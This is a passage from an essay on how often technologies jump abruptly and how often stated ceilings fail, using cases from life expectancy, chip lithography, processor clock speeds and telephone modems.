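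Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look bigger in slow fields. Before 1945, an explosive just 15% stronger than the previous best would have been a century ahead of the trend. A quantity that doubles every two years, as some measures of computing have done, would have to improve about a quadrillion-fold in one step to be as far ahead. The method can therefore miss a leap in a fast-moving field that would still disrupt anyone's plans.

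### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress. Sixty-three events caused them, since a single event can break records on several measures. Only ten of those events caused a large, robust discontinuity.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
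| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
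| George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given mass | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconductivity | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and 18 had no discontinuity of even ten years. On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in any given trend over the next five years is about 0.5%. But the chance of at least one across all 38 trends in five years is about one in six, and a thousand trends would produce about one a year. The two sides' observations can therefore be compatible, since jumps of this size rarely threaten any particular limit, but people who collect examples will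 keep finding new ones.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions through a Facebook question, a Quora question and a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore calls its frequencies a loose upper bound, although it may have missed jumps in some trends that it followed for only short periods. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so a modern trend may well have a higher risk of a jump than the average of one per thousand years. The rate has not obviously increased since then, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

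The data are also uneven. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, perhaps only because records of the machines in between are missing. Grace expects more research to change many details but not the broad picture.

Famous inventions often cause no jump in progress. AI Impacts looked for one in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived and found none. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and the previous drug also worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Particle accelerators, long-distance telecommunications and chess programs improved smoothly.

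Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most move more steadily because people search hardest for improvements in them, and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find.

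The first atomic bombs brought the most abrupt jump in explosive power but no clear gain in power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. By 1950, however, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than conventional firebombing for the same number of deaths, according to an estimate in a forum post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*.

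### Thresholds that release hidden gains

To set a record for crossing the Atlantic, an aircraft needs enough range to get across as well as speed. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a jump. But the first planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

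Planes got faster every few years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough to cross it. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed all at once.

The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case, because its range depends on its speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel at the start and then coasts, so it must be moving very fast to reach another continent. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing takes about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' table for 1945 managed 288 knots. Any missile that could cross in the 1950s therefore had to beat the record by hundreds of years of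 progress. When the Soviet R-7 flew in August 1957, the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

Someone who plotted the speeds of rockets and planes together could have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles. Rockets were improving faster, and simple physics was enough to calculate the speed they would need to reach another continent. Vannevar Bush had told senators in 1945 to leave such missiles out of their thinking. A limit based on the current leading technology is unsafe when a rival is improving faster and is held back only by a separate requirement, such as range.

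The telegraph also crossed this kind of threshold, since people were already using it on land before anyone laid a cable across the ocean. The size of its jump also depends on the researchers' choice to time a 140-character message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

### New phenomena

Nuclear weapons were so much more powerful than TNT because fission releases energy from inside the nucleus, where far more is stored than chemical explosives can release by rearranging atoms. Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, the critical mass, but it doesn't explain this jump in explosive power. Grace points out that the common analogy between the bomb and sudden progress in AI refers to the threshold, at which a single pile of uranium goes quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive, and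 not to the jump in power.

Money complicates this explanation. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* says that the United States spent roughly 1% of a year's GDP on the bomb, spread over a few years. Progress sped up just as the money arrived, so the two were probably connected. The page suggests that the physics may have attracted the spending. Once physicists could see that a bomb was possible but would need an enormous effort before it gave any result, there was little reason to spend small sums every year. That seems plausible, and it means that a sudden rise in funding can be an early sign of a jump.

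The discovery of high-temperature superconductors disproved a stated limit. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. Researchers discovered the first one in 1911. It worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and over the next 75 years the record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductivity works, and physicists took their theory to rule it out above about 30 kelvin.

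In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that was superconducting at 35 kelvin. The next year, a related material, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. At the previous rate of progress, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years instead of one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists it as a 140-year discontinuity. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

The 1986 discovery was the bigger shock to theory, because nobody expected a ceramic to behave like this, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A careful forecaster who revised the limit after that discovery would have had about a year before the much larger jump.

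AI Impacts takes the 30-kelvin ceiling from an online University of Cambridge course, which says that people believed in it until 1986 and that the theory appeared to support it. The theory describes conventional superconductors, in which crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs, and the new ceramics did not fit it. People had mistaken a limit on one mechanism for a limit set by physical law. Even the limit for conventional superconductors is uncertain. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, from the Centro de Física de Materiales, describes a 2025 attempt to calculate how high these materials can go at ordinary pressure.

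The burst of progress ended almost as suddenly as it began. Sabine's Newsletter reported in 2026 that researchers in Texas had achieved superconductivity at 151 kelvin at normal pressure, and that the previous record of 133 kelvin had stood since 1993. The record therefore rose 18 kelvin in 33 years, or about 0.55 kelvin a year, not much faster than before 1986. A physicist who predicted in 1994 that nothing would beat 150 kelvin at normal pressure for thirty years would have been right.

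### Spending, ambition and records that stood

Some jumps happened because someone decided to build a thing much larger than needed. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it and it became a cable-layer. By many measures, it remained the largest ship ever built for forty years.

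The size of this jump depends heavily on the assumed trend. British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a curve that steepened towards the vertical. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400. The curve fits the past better than an exponential does, but it was absurd as a forecast because it implied that ships would become infinitely large around the late 1860s.

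The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and it could fire a shell 42 kilometres into the air. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was mostly meant to frighten people. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, a limit on what engineers could build would have been wrong for years without anyone noticing, even as a forecast of what they would build looked accurate.

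The pyramids are the most extreme example of a long-standing record. Egyptian builders went from a height of 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built higher until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. Some modern records have also stood for decades. AI Impacts finds that the land speed record did not move for 24 years after 1939 or for 27 years after 1970, and the record for the tallest structure stood for 46 years from 1963.

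A leap can also be the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The airspeed record, for instance, rose by 16 miles per hour each year before a jump in 1956 and by 129 afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Still, it suggests that a limit calculated from the old rate should be discarded after a jump, even if the jump didn't exceed it.

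### Small steps are common

Most improvements amount to far less than a century's worth of progress, but they still tend to come in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components in the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products, so that one outlier would not count, and tracked the best value reached so far. They defined an advance as any rise of more than about 1.26-fold between observations, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

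Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain supplied an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, compared with the third expected under perfectly steady growth.

Part of that contrast comes from the method. Each of those periods starts with a year the researchers picked for its big gain, so the first year was likely to dominate. Gaps in the data can also make several years of slow improvement look like one step. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they can't claim to have found a mechanism without comparing their results with models of smooth progress and of rare random events. The result doesn't depend much on the threshold they chose, though. The share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds from about 1.12-fold to twofold.

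These steps are too small to compare with the atomic bomb, whose 2,250-fold gain equals about 33 successive steps of 1.26-fold. A wider set of 204 capabilities had 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or one about every nine years. If a component improved 1.26-fold every nine years, a jump equal to a century of progress would be about 13-fold.

The two kinds of jump therefore require very different limits. Suppose somebody predicts that no component of a certain type will beat today's best by more than a quarter within five years. If each year brings an independent 11% chance of such an advance, the prediction has about a 44% chance of being wrong. The real figure for components in general may be lower, because the researchers kept only capabilities that had changed noticeably. A prediction that leaves room for a few ordinary steps is much safer.

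A new record also changes little about most other products on offer. For a typical capability among the 29, only 1.46% of products came within 25% of the best value reached so far. This figure counts products rather than sales, so it doesn't measure adoption directly, but it shows that manufacturers keep selling older specifications long after better ones appear.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), whose work M'Hamdi and Jeong build on, had earlier found the same stepwise pattern in 14 technologies across four markets. The technologies improved in irregular steps separated by periods of little improvement, whereas managers had often expected a single S-shaped curve of slow start, rapid growth and levelling off. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait as a rival to Moore's law and other rules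 that assume a smooth path.

### When the next record will come

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 racing, and measured time in attempts instead of years. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool, the hundredth would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce only seven or eight records on average. Records would keep arriving at a steady rate if every attempt instead had the same fixed chance of beating the best so far. In all nine fields, the actual pace was between these two.

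To explain this, they divide attempts into radical ones, which start afresh, and incremental ones, which change one part of the best existing solution. An incremental success moves the search on to the next part, where there may be more easy gains, so records come in clusters. Then improvements get harder to find, and there is a long wait for the next record.

In their model, a record that has survived *Q* attempts has about a *Q*/(*Q* + *w*) chance of surviving at least *w* more, as long as *w* is small compared with all the attempts made so far. A record that has lasted 100 attempts has an even chance of lasting another 100, and about one chance in ten of lasting another 900. So a long-standing record is more likely to last than a fresh one, but it can still be broken. This formula doesn't predict how large the next improvement will be.

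Long-range forecasts do much worse. If records arrived independently, most tasks in a group averaging 100 records each would finish with between 80 and 120. Yin and Wang found that the spread grows roughly in proportion to the average, because early bursts lead to more bursts and early stalls to more stalls. Two tasks in the same field can therefore end up with very different numbers of records. This gives some support to setting limits for the next year or two but not for the next twenty.

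The rule may not apply to products when time is measured in years. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether an advance became less likely the more years had passed since the last one. They found a slight tendency, but it disappeared when they accounted for slow changes in the overall rate of advances.

They also tested whether market conditions give any warning. One forecasting model used four facts about a capability's own history, and another added twenty facts about the products around it, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the top and how quickly the typical product was improving. They fitted both models only to data from earlier years and used them to predict the next year. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

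The larger model was also badly calibrated. Advances it rated 20 to 30% likely occurred 10.7% of the time, and those it rated 30 to 40% likely occurred 10% of the time. Advances occurred in about 11% of all cases, so predicting that base rate every time would have been more accurate on the model's most confident predictions.

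## Ceilings stated in advance: life expectancy, chip-making and telephone modems

Records of past progress seldom include what people expected beforehand. A ceiling stated in advance does record an expectation, and anyone can check later whether it was exceeded. Demographers have published many ceilings for life expectancy, mostly by working out what the medicine of their time could achieve. Chip engineers calculated theirs from an optical formula, using assumed values for some of its terms, and telephone engineers based theirs on a mathematical theorem.

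### Record life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth, as governments usually report it, is the average age at death of a hypothetical group of people who face this year's death rates at every age, rather than a forecast. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) identified the country with the highest female life expectancy in each year since 1840. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2002, at almost 85. The record rose by 0.243 years per year over that period, so steadily that a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation. The men's record rose by 0.222 years per year.

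During much of that climb, experts said it was nearly over. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach and calculated life expectancy at those rates. He got 64.75 years for both sexes, when the American figure was about 57. He explicitly assumed "present knowledge", no radical innovations and no evolutionary change in the human body.

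Those conditions seem to protect Dublin from later surprises such as antibiotics, but women in New Zealand's non-Maori population had already passed his ceiling without any, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years in 1921. Dublin had no data from New Zealand. Demographers have since questioned this example because the settlers were a small and highly selected group. Even without New Zealand, the ceiling was later passed. The article, which Leitl (2002) reposted to a mailing list in *Re: Lifespan*, gives average life expectancy for the whole world as about 65 for men and 70 for women.

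Others set higher limits and were also wrong. A longer version of the article, in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), adds a 1947 report that put the upper limit of life expectancy for American-born white men in 2000 at 72.1 years, and a 1973 study that gave 77.5 as the most likely limit. Roser (2020) redrew the original chart with newer data in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. The chart shows the limits as horizontal lines, and record life expectancy crosses them one after another.

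Oeppen and Vaupel calculate that record life expectancy passed these ceilings an average of five years after publication. That average makes the forecasters look slightly worse than they were, because it covers only the ceilings that broke, and the article mentions that some recent ones hadn't. A ceiling that lasted fifty years would enter the average only after it broke. Dublin also worked from American life tables, so the longest-lived women in the world were a harder test than the one he had set himself. Even so, a long run of ceilings failed within a few years, which is a poor record however the cases are selected.

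Life expectancy in a long-lived country rises in a straight line if death rates at every age fall by a constant percentage each year. A fall of N percent a year adds about N years of life expectancy per decade, so gaining 2.4 years a decade requires death rates to keep falling by about 2.4% a year. Until 1950, most of the gain came from lower death rates among the young, and after that from lower death rates among people over 65. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more in 2002.

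S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 2001 that future gains in life expectancy could not match past ones, because the gains from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood can be made only once. Oeppen and Vaupel replied that record life expectancy had kept rising at the same pace after most of those gains had been made. In the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, a critic said they were ignoring the biology and looking only at mathematics. Oeppen accepted that there must be a limit but objected that nobody had shown it was near.

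The line tracks the record life expectancy, which different countries have held. In the Swedish agency's volume, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho argue that a leading country tends to fall away from the line after a while, and another takes over. Someone planning pensions for one country therefore can't assume that it will follow the record. But assuming a ceiling could be expensive too. In 1999 the US Social Security Administration forecast a life expectancy of 83.9 years for American women in 2070. If the record kept rising and the United States stayed between one and ten years behind it, the figure would be between 92.5 and 101.5.

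### Signs of a slowdown

Olshansky had published two ceilings of his own in 1990. One was that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than 35 further years unless somebody found a way to control ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. The other, as *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* recounts, was that life expectancy at birth would level off at around 85, or 88 for women and 82 for men. Olshansky waited 34 years to test whether it has held, and considers the answer "a definitive yes".

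In 2024 he and his colleagues published the test in *Nature Aging*. They compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains in life expectancy slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their progress recently. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that gains fell below 0.2 years per year in several countries. In Hong Kong, where people live longest, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100. According to Scimex's *Our lifespans aren't getting much longer*, the researchers doubt that more than 15% of women or 5% of men in any population will reach that age unless somebody slows ageing itself.

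They call further "radical" life extension, meaning roughly the twentieth-century pace of three years per decade, implausible this century under the same condition. That pace is faster than Oeppen and Vaupel's line, so life expectancy could follow the line exactly without its rise counting as radical. The gains below 0.2 years per year are better evidence against the line, because they are slower than both rates.

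The researchers also offer a reason for the slowdown. Saving a baby adds decades to a life, while an 85-year-old saved from one disease usually lives long enough to develop another. Peter Attia MD, a physician's website, reports their estimate that preventing every death before age 50 would now add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy. Most further gains depend on death rates among old people, so the disagreement is largely about how fast those rates can keep falling.

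Jan Vijg, a geneticist who had himself proposed a limit on lifespan, told Scientific American that the study's approach made "perfect sense". In ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*, the demographer Mark Hayward called it a valuable addition to the field. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, worries that the study's findings will lead people to stop funding attempts to slow ageing. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), he agrees that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but points out that nobody had introduced a treatment meant to do so. Data from a period without such treatments can't show whether they will work. Worms, flies and mice live longer on 20 or 30% fewer calories, and researchers don't yet know whether people would.

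Mair is right about the logic, and Olshansky's condition about ageing already allows for it. The condition also makes the claim harder to refute, because if life expectancy rises sharply in 2050, his supporters can say that somebody must have slowed ageing. The claim can work as a forecast only if somebody specifies now what would count as slowing ageing, apart from people living longer.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) gives firmer support for a slowdown. It studies real generations, or cohorts, each made up of everyone born in a given year, in 23 rich countries. According to INED, the French demographic institute, life expectancy rose from 62 years for people born in 1900 to 80 for those born in 1938. In the leading countries, it rose by about 0.46 years with each cohort. At that pace, people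 born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

The researchers used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live. In all six, life expectancy rose more slowly than before, by 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, and no cohort reached an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, because deaths at that age used to be common and are now rare. Everyone in the study is already past that age, so this part of the slowdown was observed rather than forecast.

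Forecasts of this kind have been too low before, so the researchers tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose actual lifespans they could check. For the leading countries, the average error ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 years, depending on the method. A similar error could explain up to 79% of the gap between the new forecast and the old trend for the worst method, and 13% for the best. The researchers also doubled the expected improvement in death rates. In Switzerland, this raised the average gain in life expectancy from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier 0.52. The slowdown is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

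Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. They followed 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the regions with the shortest lives, gains in life expectancy shrank sharply after 2005. Women there gained 94 days a year in the 1990s but only 39 a year in the 2010s. They write that progress stayed remarkably stable in the leading regions, and that human life has therefore not reached its limit.

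Their table is less encouraging for women than that summary. In the top tenth of regions, women's annual gain fell from 60 days in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s. In the single best region it averaged 49 days over the whole period, compared with the 89 needed to keep up with Oeppen and Vaupel's line. Men in the best region gained 82 days a year, almost exactly the old pace for the men's record. The comparison is rough because these are European regions rather than world record-holders, but it suggests that gains have slowed more for women, who live longer.

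Bonnet and colleagues found that the regions that led in the 1990s slowed down afterwards, and others replaced them. The western part of inner London climbed from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019. Some of this may be a change in who lives there, since a district can raise its average by attracting healthy, well-paid people, which doesn't help anyone else live longer.

Nobody has found a maximum for human life expectancy, and past attempts to calculate one mostly reflected the medicine of their time. A limit on the *rate* of gain would have been much more reliable. Record female life expectancy followed its trend line so closely that a demographer who said, at almost any time since 1840, that it would rise by no more than five years in the next decade would rarely have been wrong. That limit would also have been useful for pensions, and setting it requires no theory of how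 long a human body can last.

### Printing smaller than the experts thought possible

Manufacturers print the circuits on a chip with light, a process called optical lithography. They coat a slice of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and project onto it the image of a patterned plate, the mask. Developing the resist leaves a stencil for the next step, and a manufacturer may repeat the process twenty times for one chip. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the industry cares greatly about the smallest feature it can print. Its width is

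W = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. Fine details in the mask spread the light out at steep angles, and a wider lens catches more of it. The factor k₁ covers nearly everything else, including the chemistry of the resist, the design of the mask and how well the factory controls its process. A smaller k₁ means finer features.

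Experts began confidently predicting the end of optical lithography in 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning as part of an industry study that included interviews with over a hundred people. They took k₁ to be about 1 and the largest practical NA to be 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so they could print features of about 2,600 nanometres. The experts doubted that anyone could go much below a wavelength of 240 nanometres, which gave a final limit of about 1,440 nanometres. (Henderson calls this light the "i-line", a name that engineers normally use for 365 nanometres.) The experts concluded that beams of electrons or X-rays, which have far shorter wavelengths, would have to take over before 1990.

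The limit on the lens looked like physics. A wide lens has a shallow depth of focus, the distance above or below the silicon surface at which the image stays sharp. This depth is about 0.5 × λ / NA², so it shrinks with the square of the NA. Around 1980, chipmakers needed it to be about three times the width of their smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, that requirement is

0.5 × λ / NA² = 3 × λ / NA

The wavelength cancels out, so with a ratio of 3 the largest usable NA is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167, at any wavelength. The algebra is correct, but the 3 reflected how much error the factories of the day had to allow for, not a law of optics. As their methods improved, they learned to work with a ratio of about 1, and the largest usable NA tripled to 0.5.

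Two more assumptions failed at about the same time. The leading machines used mirrors, which are hard to build with an NA above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978 and soon replaced them. Nikon and Canon, both experienced lens makers, then entered the market and improved the lenses faster than the experts had thought possible. Better resists and tighter control also reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit to around 200 nanometres.

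As optical lithography improved, the technologies that were supposed to replace it had to meet harder targets. Designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres. By 1994 the machines had to reach about 100 nanometres to be worth buying, and the masks were fragile and the X-ray sources extremely expensive. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

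Henderson argues that engineers had been improving one design for so long that they no longer noticed their assumptions. They treated the performance of current lenses, resists and factories as fixed, and used the formula to calculate a precise limit from those assumptions. This explanation fits the evidence well. But she chose lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so her study shows how a technical ceiling can fail but not how often that happens. She also reported the industry's 1994 prediction, which was wrong too, that at current rates of progress optical machines would lose their lead in three or four years.

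The later machines changed all three terms of the formula. Here is how a typical early setup with glass lenses compares with a late one.

| Term | Early setup | Late setup | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (λ) | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3 times |
| Numerical aperture (NA) | 0.28 | 1.35 | 4.8 times |
| Process factor (k₁) | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.9 times |
| Smallest feature (W) | about 1,250 nm | about 40 nm | 31 times |

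The lens contributed the most, although the experts of 1977 had thought it could hardly be improved further, and the wavelength term, which they considered the real barrier, contributed the least.

Physical limits apply here. The NA equals the refractive index of the material in front of the lens multiplied by the sine of an angle. A sine can't exceed 1 and air has an index of almost exactly 1, so no lens working in air can have an NA above 1. Engineers reached 1.35 by putting water, which has a higher index, between the lens and the silicon. The k₁ factor can't go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, because the light that carries the pattern would then fall outside the lens. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, the smallest possible half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is about 36 nanometres.

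Chipmakers then printed the pattern in two or more passes, placing the lines of one pass between those of another. Each exposure still obeyed the limit. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello describes factories printing features at one-twentieth of the wavelength, or just under 10 nanometres, and adds, "Nobody predicted this." He works for Nikon, which sells lithography machines, but his claim about the forecasts is consistent with Henderson's.

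Forecasts for the next technology, extreme ultraviolet light, were too optimistic. It has a far shorter wavelength, and its developers planned to have it ready as early as 2004, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum. It was still not ready when the lithographer Chris Mack wrote that article in 2015. Chipmakers began using it in volume around 2019. The prediction that something would replace ordinary ultraviolet light for the finest work came true some forty years after it was first made with confidence.

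### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

The same industry ran into another limit, on clock speed, that has held for twenty years. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 million steps per second, or 66 megahertz, in 1993. The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, nearly sixty times as fast. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors could reach just over 6 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years, they would have reached almost 4,000 gigahertz by then.

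Heat stopped them. A transistor uses energy every time it switches, and the power it turns into heat is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge is needed to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In the 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM worked out why shrinking transistors had brought such large gains. If engineers make every dimension 30% smaller, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the voltage can fall by the same proportion, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so a square centimetre of chip runs faster but gives off about as much heat as before.

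This works only if the voltage keeps falling. If it stays the same, the power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, on half the area. The heat from each square centimetre then doubles with every generation and is sixteen times as high after four.

In the early 2000s, as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, engineers had to stop cutting the voltage so quickly because, Mack explains, electrons were leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. To run quickly at a lower voltage, a transistor must also switch on at a lower voltage, and then it doesn't switch off properly. At room temperature, each time the switching point is lowered by 60 thousandths of a volt, at least ten times as much current leaks through in the off state. The leak comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, which doesn't shrink along with the transistor. Dennard's group had pointed out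 the problem in 1974.

In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that, if trends continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and the surface of the Sun by about 2015. Intel still expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz. An outsider who trusted the steady rise in clock speeds over the physics of heat would have been badly wrong, as would anyone who had concluded from lithography that the industry always overcomes its technical limits.

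Chipmakers found other ways to make computers more powerful. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip, and Mack attributes much of the later gain in performance to this. The ceiling therefore held for clock speed but not for computing as a whole. Even the ceiling on clock speed depends on ordinary conditions, since enthusiasts have run processors at about 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium.

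### The speed of a telephone line

Before broadband, most home computers reached the internet through a modem, which turned data into sounds that a telephone line could carry. Modems sent 300 bits per second in the 1960s, 2,400 in the mid-1980s and 28,800 in 1994. They reached 33,600 in 1996, and many engineers believed, with good reason, that modems could get very little faster.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, its capacity. Below this rate, a sufficiently clever code can make errors as rare as anyone wants. Above it, no code can do so, including codes that nobody has invented yet. For a channel with evenly spread random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

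C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the channel carries, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise.

A telephone call carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so the bandwidth, B, is about 3,100 hertz. On a good line, the signal is about 35 decibels above the noise, or 3,162 times as powerful. The capacity is therefore 3,100 × log₂(3,163), or about 36,000 bits per second.

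A rougher calculation explains this figure. A channel with a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz can carry 6,200 independent values per second. Noise blurs each value, so the receiver can distinguish only about 56 levels, the square root of 3,163. Choosing one of 56 levels conveys about 5.8 bits, so 6,200 values per second convey about 36,000 bits per second.

At 33,600 bits per second, modems had reached 93% of the line's capacity. Extra power would have helped very little, because doubling the signal's power adds only one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth, or about 3,100 bits per second in total. Doubling the capacity would have required a signal about 3,000 times as powerful.

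The following year, companies began selling modems that could receive up to 56,000 bits per second over the same telephone lines. Shannon's proof still held, but the calculation had assumed that the signal would be converted from analogue to digital along the way, and data coming from an internet provider no longer needed that conversion.

By the 1990s, telephone exchanges sent calls to each other digitally. The exchange measured the voltage on a caller's line 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels. The rounding errors behaved like noise and made up a large part of the noise in the 35-decibel figure. But internet providers had digital connections to the network, so their data could reach the customer's exchange without rounding. The exchange then turned each number into a voltage, and the modem at home had to identify it. Some of the 256 levels were too close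 together to tell apart reliably, so the designers used 7 bits per voltage instead of 8, which gave 56,000 bits per second (8,000 × 7).

Data sent from the home still started as an analogue signal, and the exchange had to round it. The old ceiling's assumptions therefore still held in that direction, and at first these modems could send no faster than 33,600 bits per second.

Digital subscriber lines (DSL) increased the bandwidth. The copper wire between a house and the exchange can carry frequencies far above 3,400 hertz, but telephone companies had filtered them out because people can understand speech without them. DSL puts new equipment at the exchange and, in its early form, uses frequencies up to about 1.1 million hertz, which is about 350 times the bandwidth of a call. Shannon's theorem still applies, but even if the signal averaged only 20 decibels above the noise, the limit would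 be over 7 million bits per second. Real lines vary a great deal because high frequencies fade quickly with distance, but home connections of several million bits per second became common.

### What made a ceiling hold

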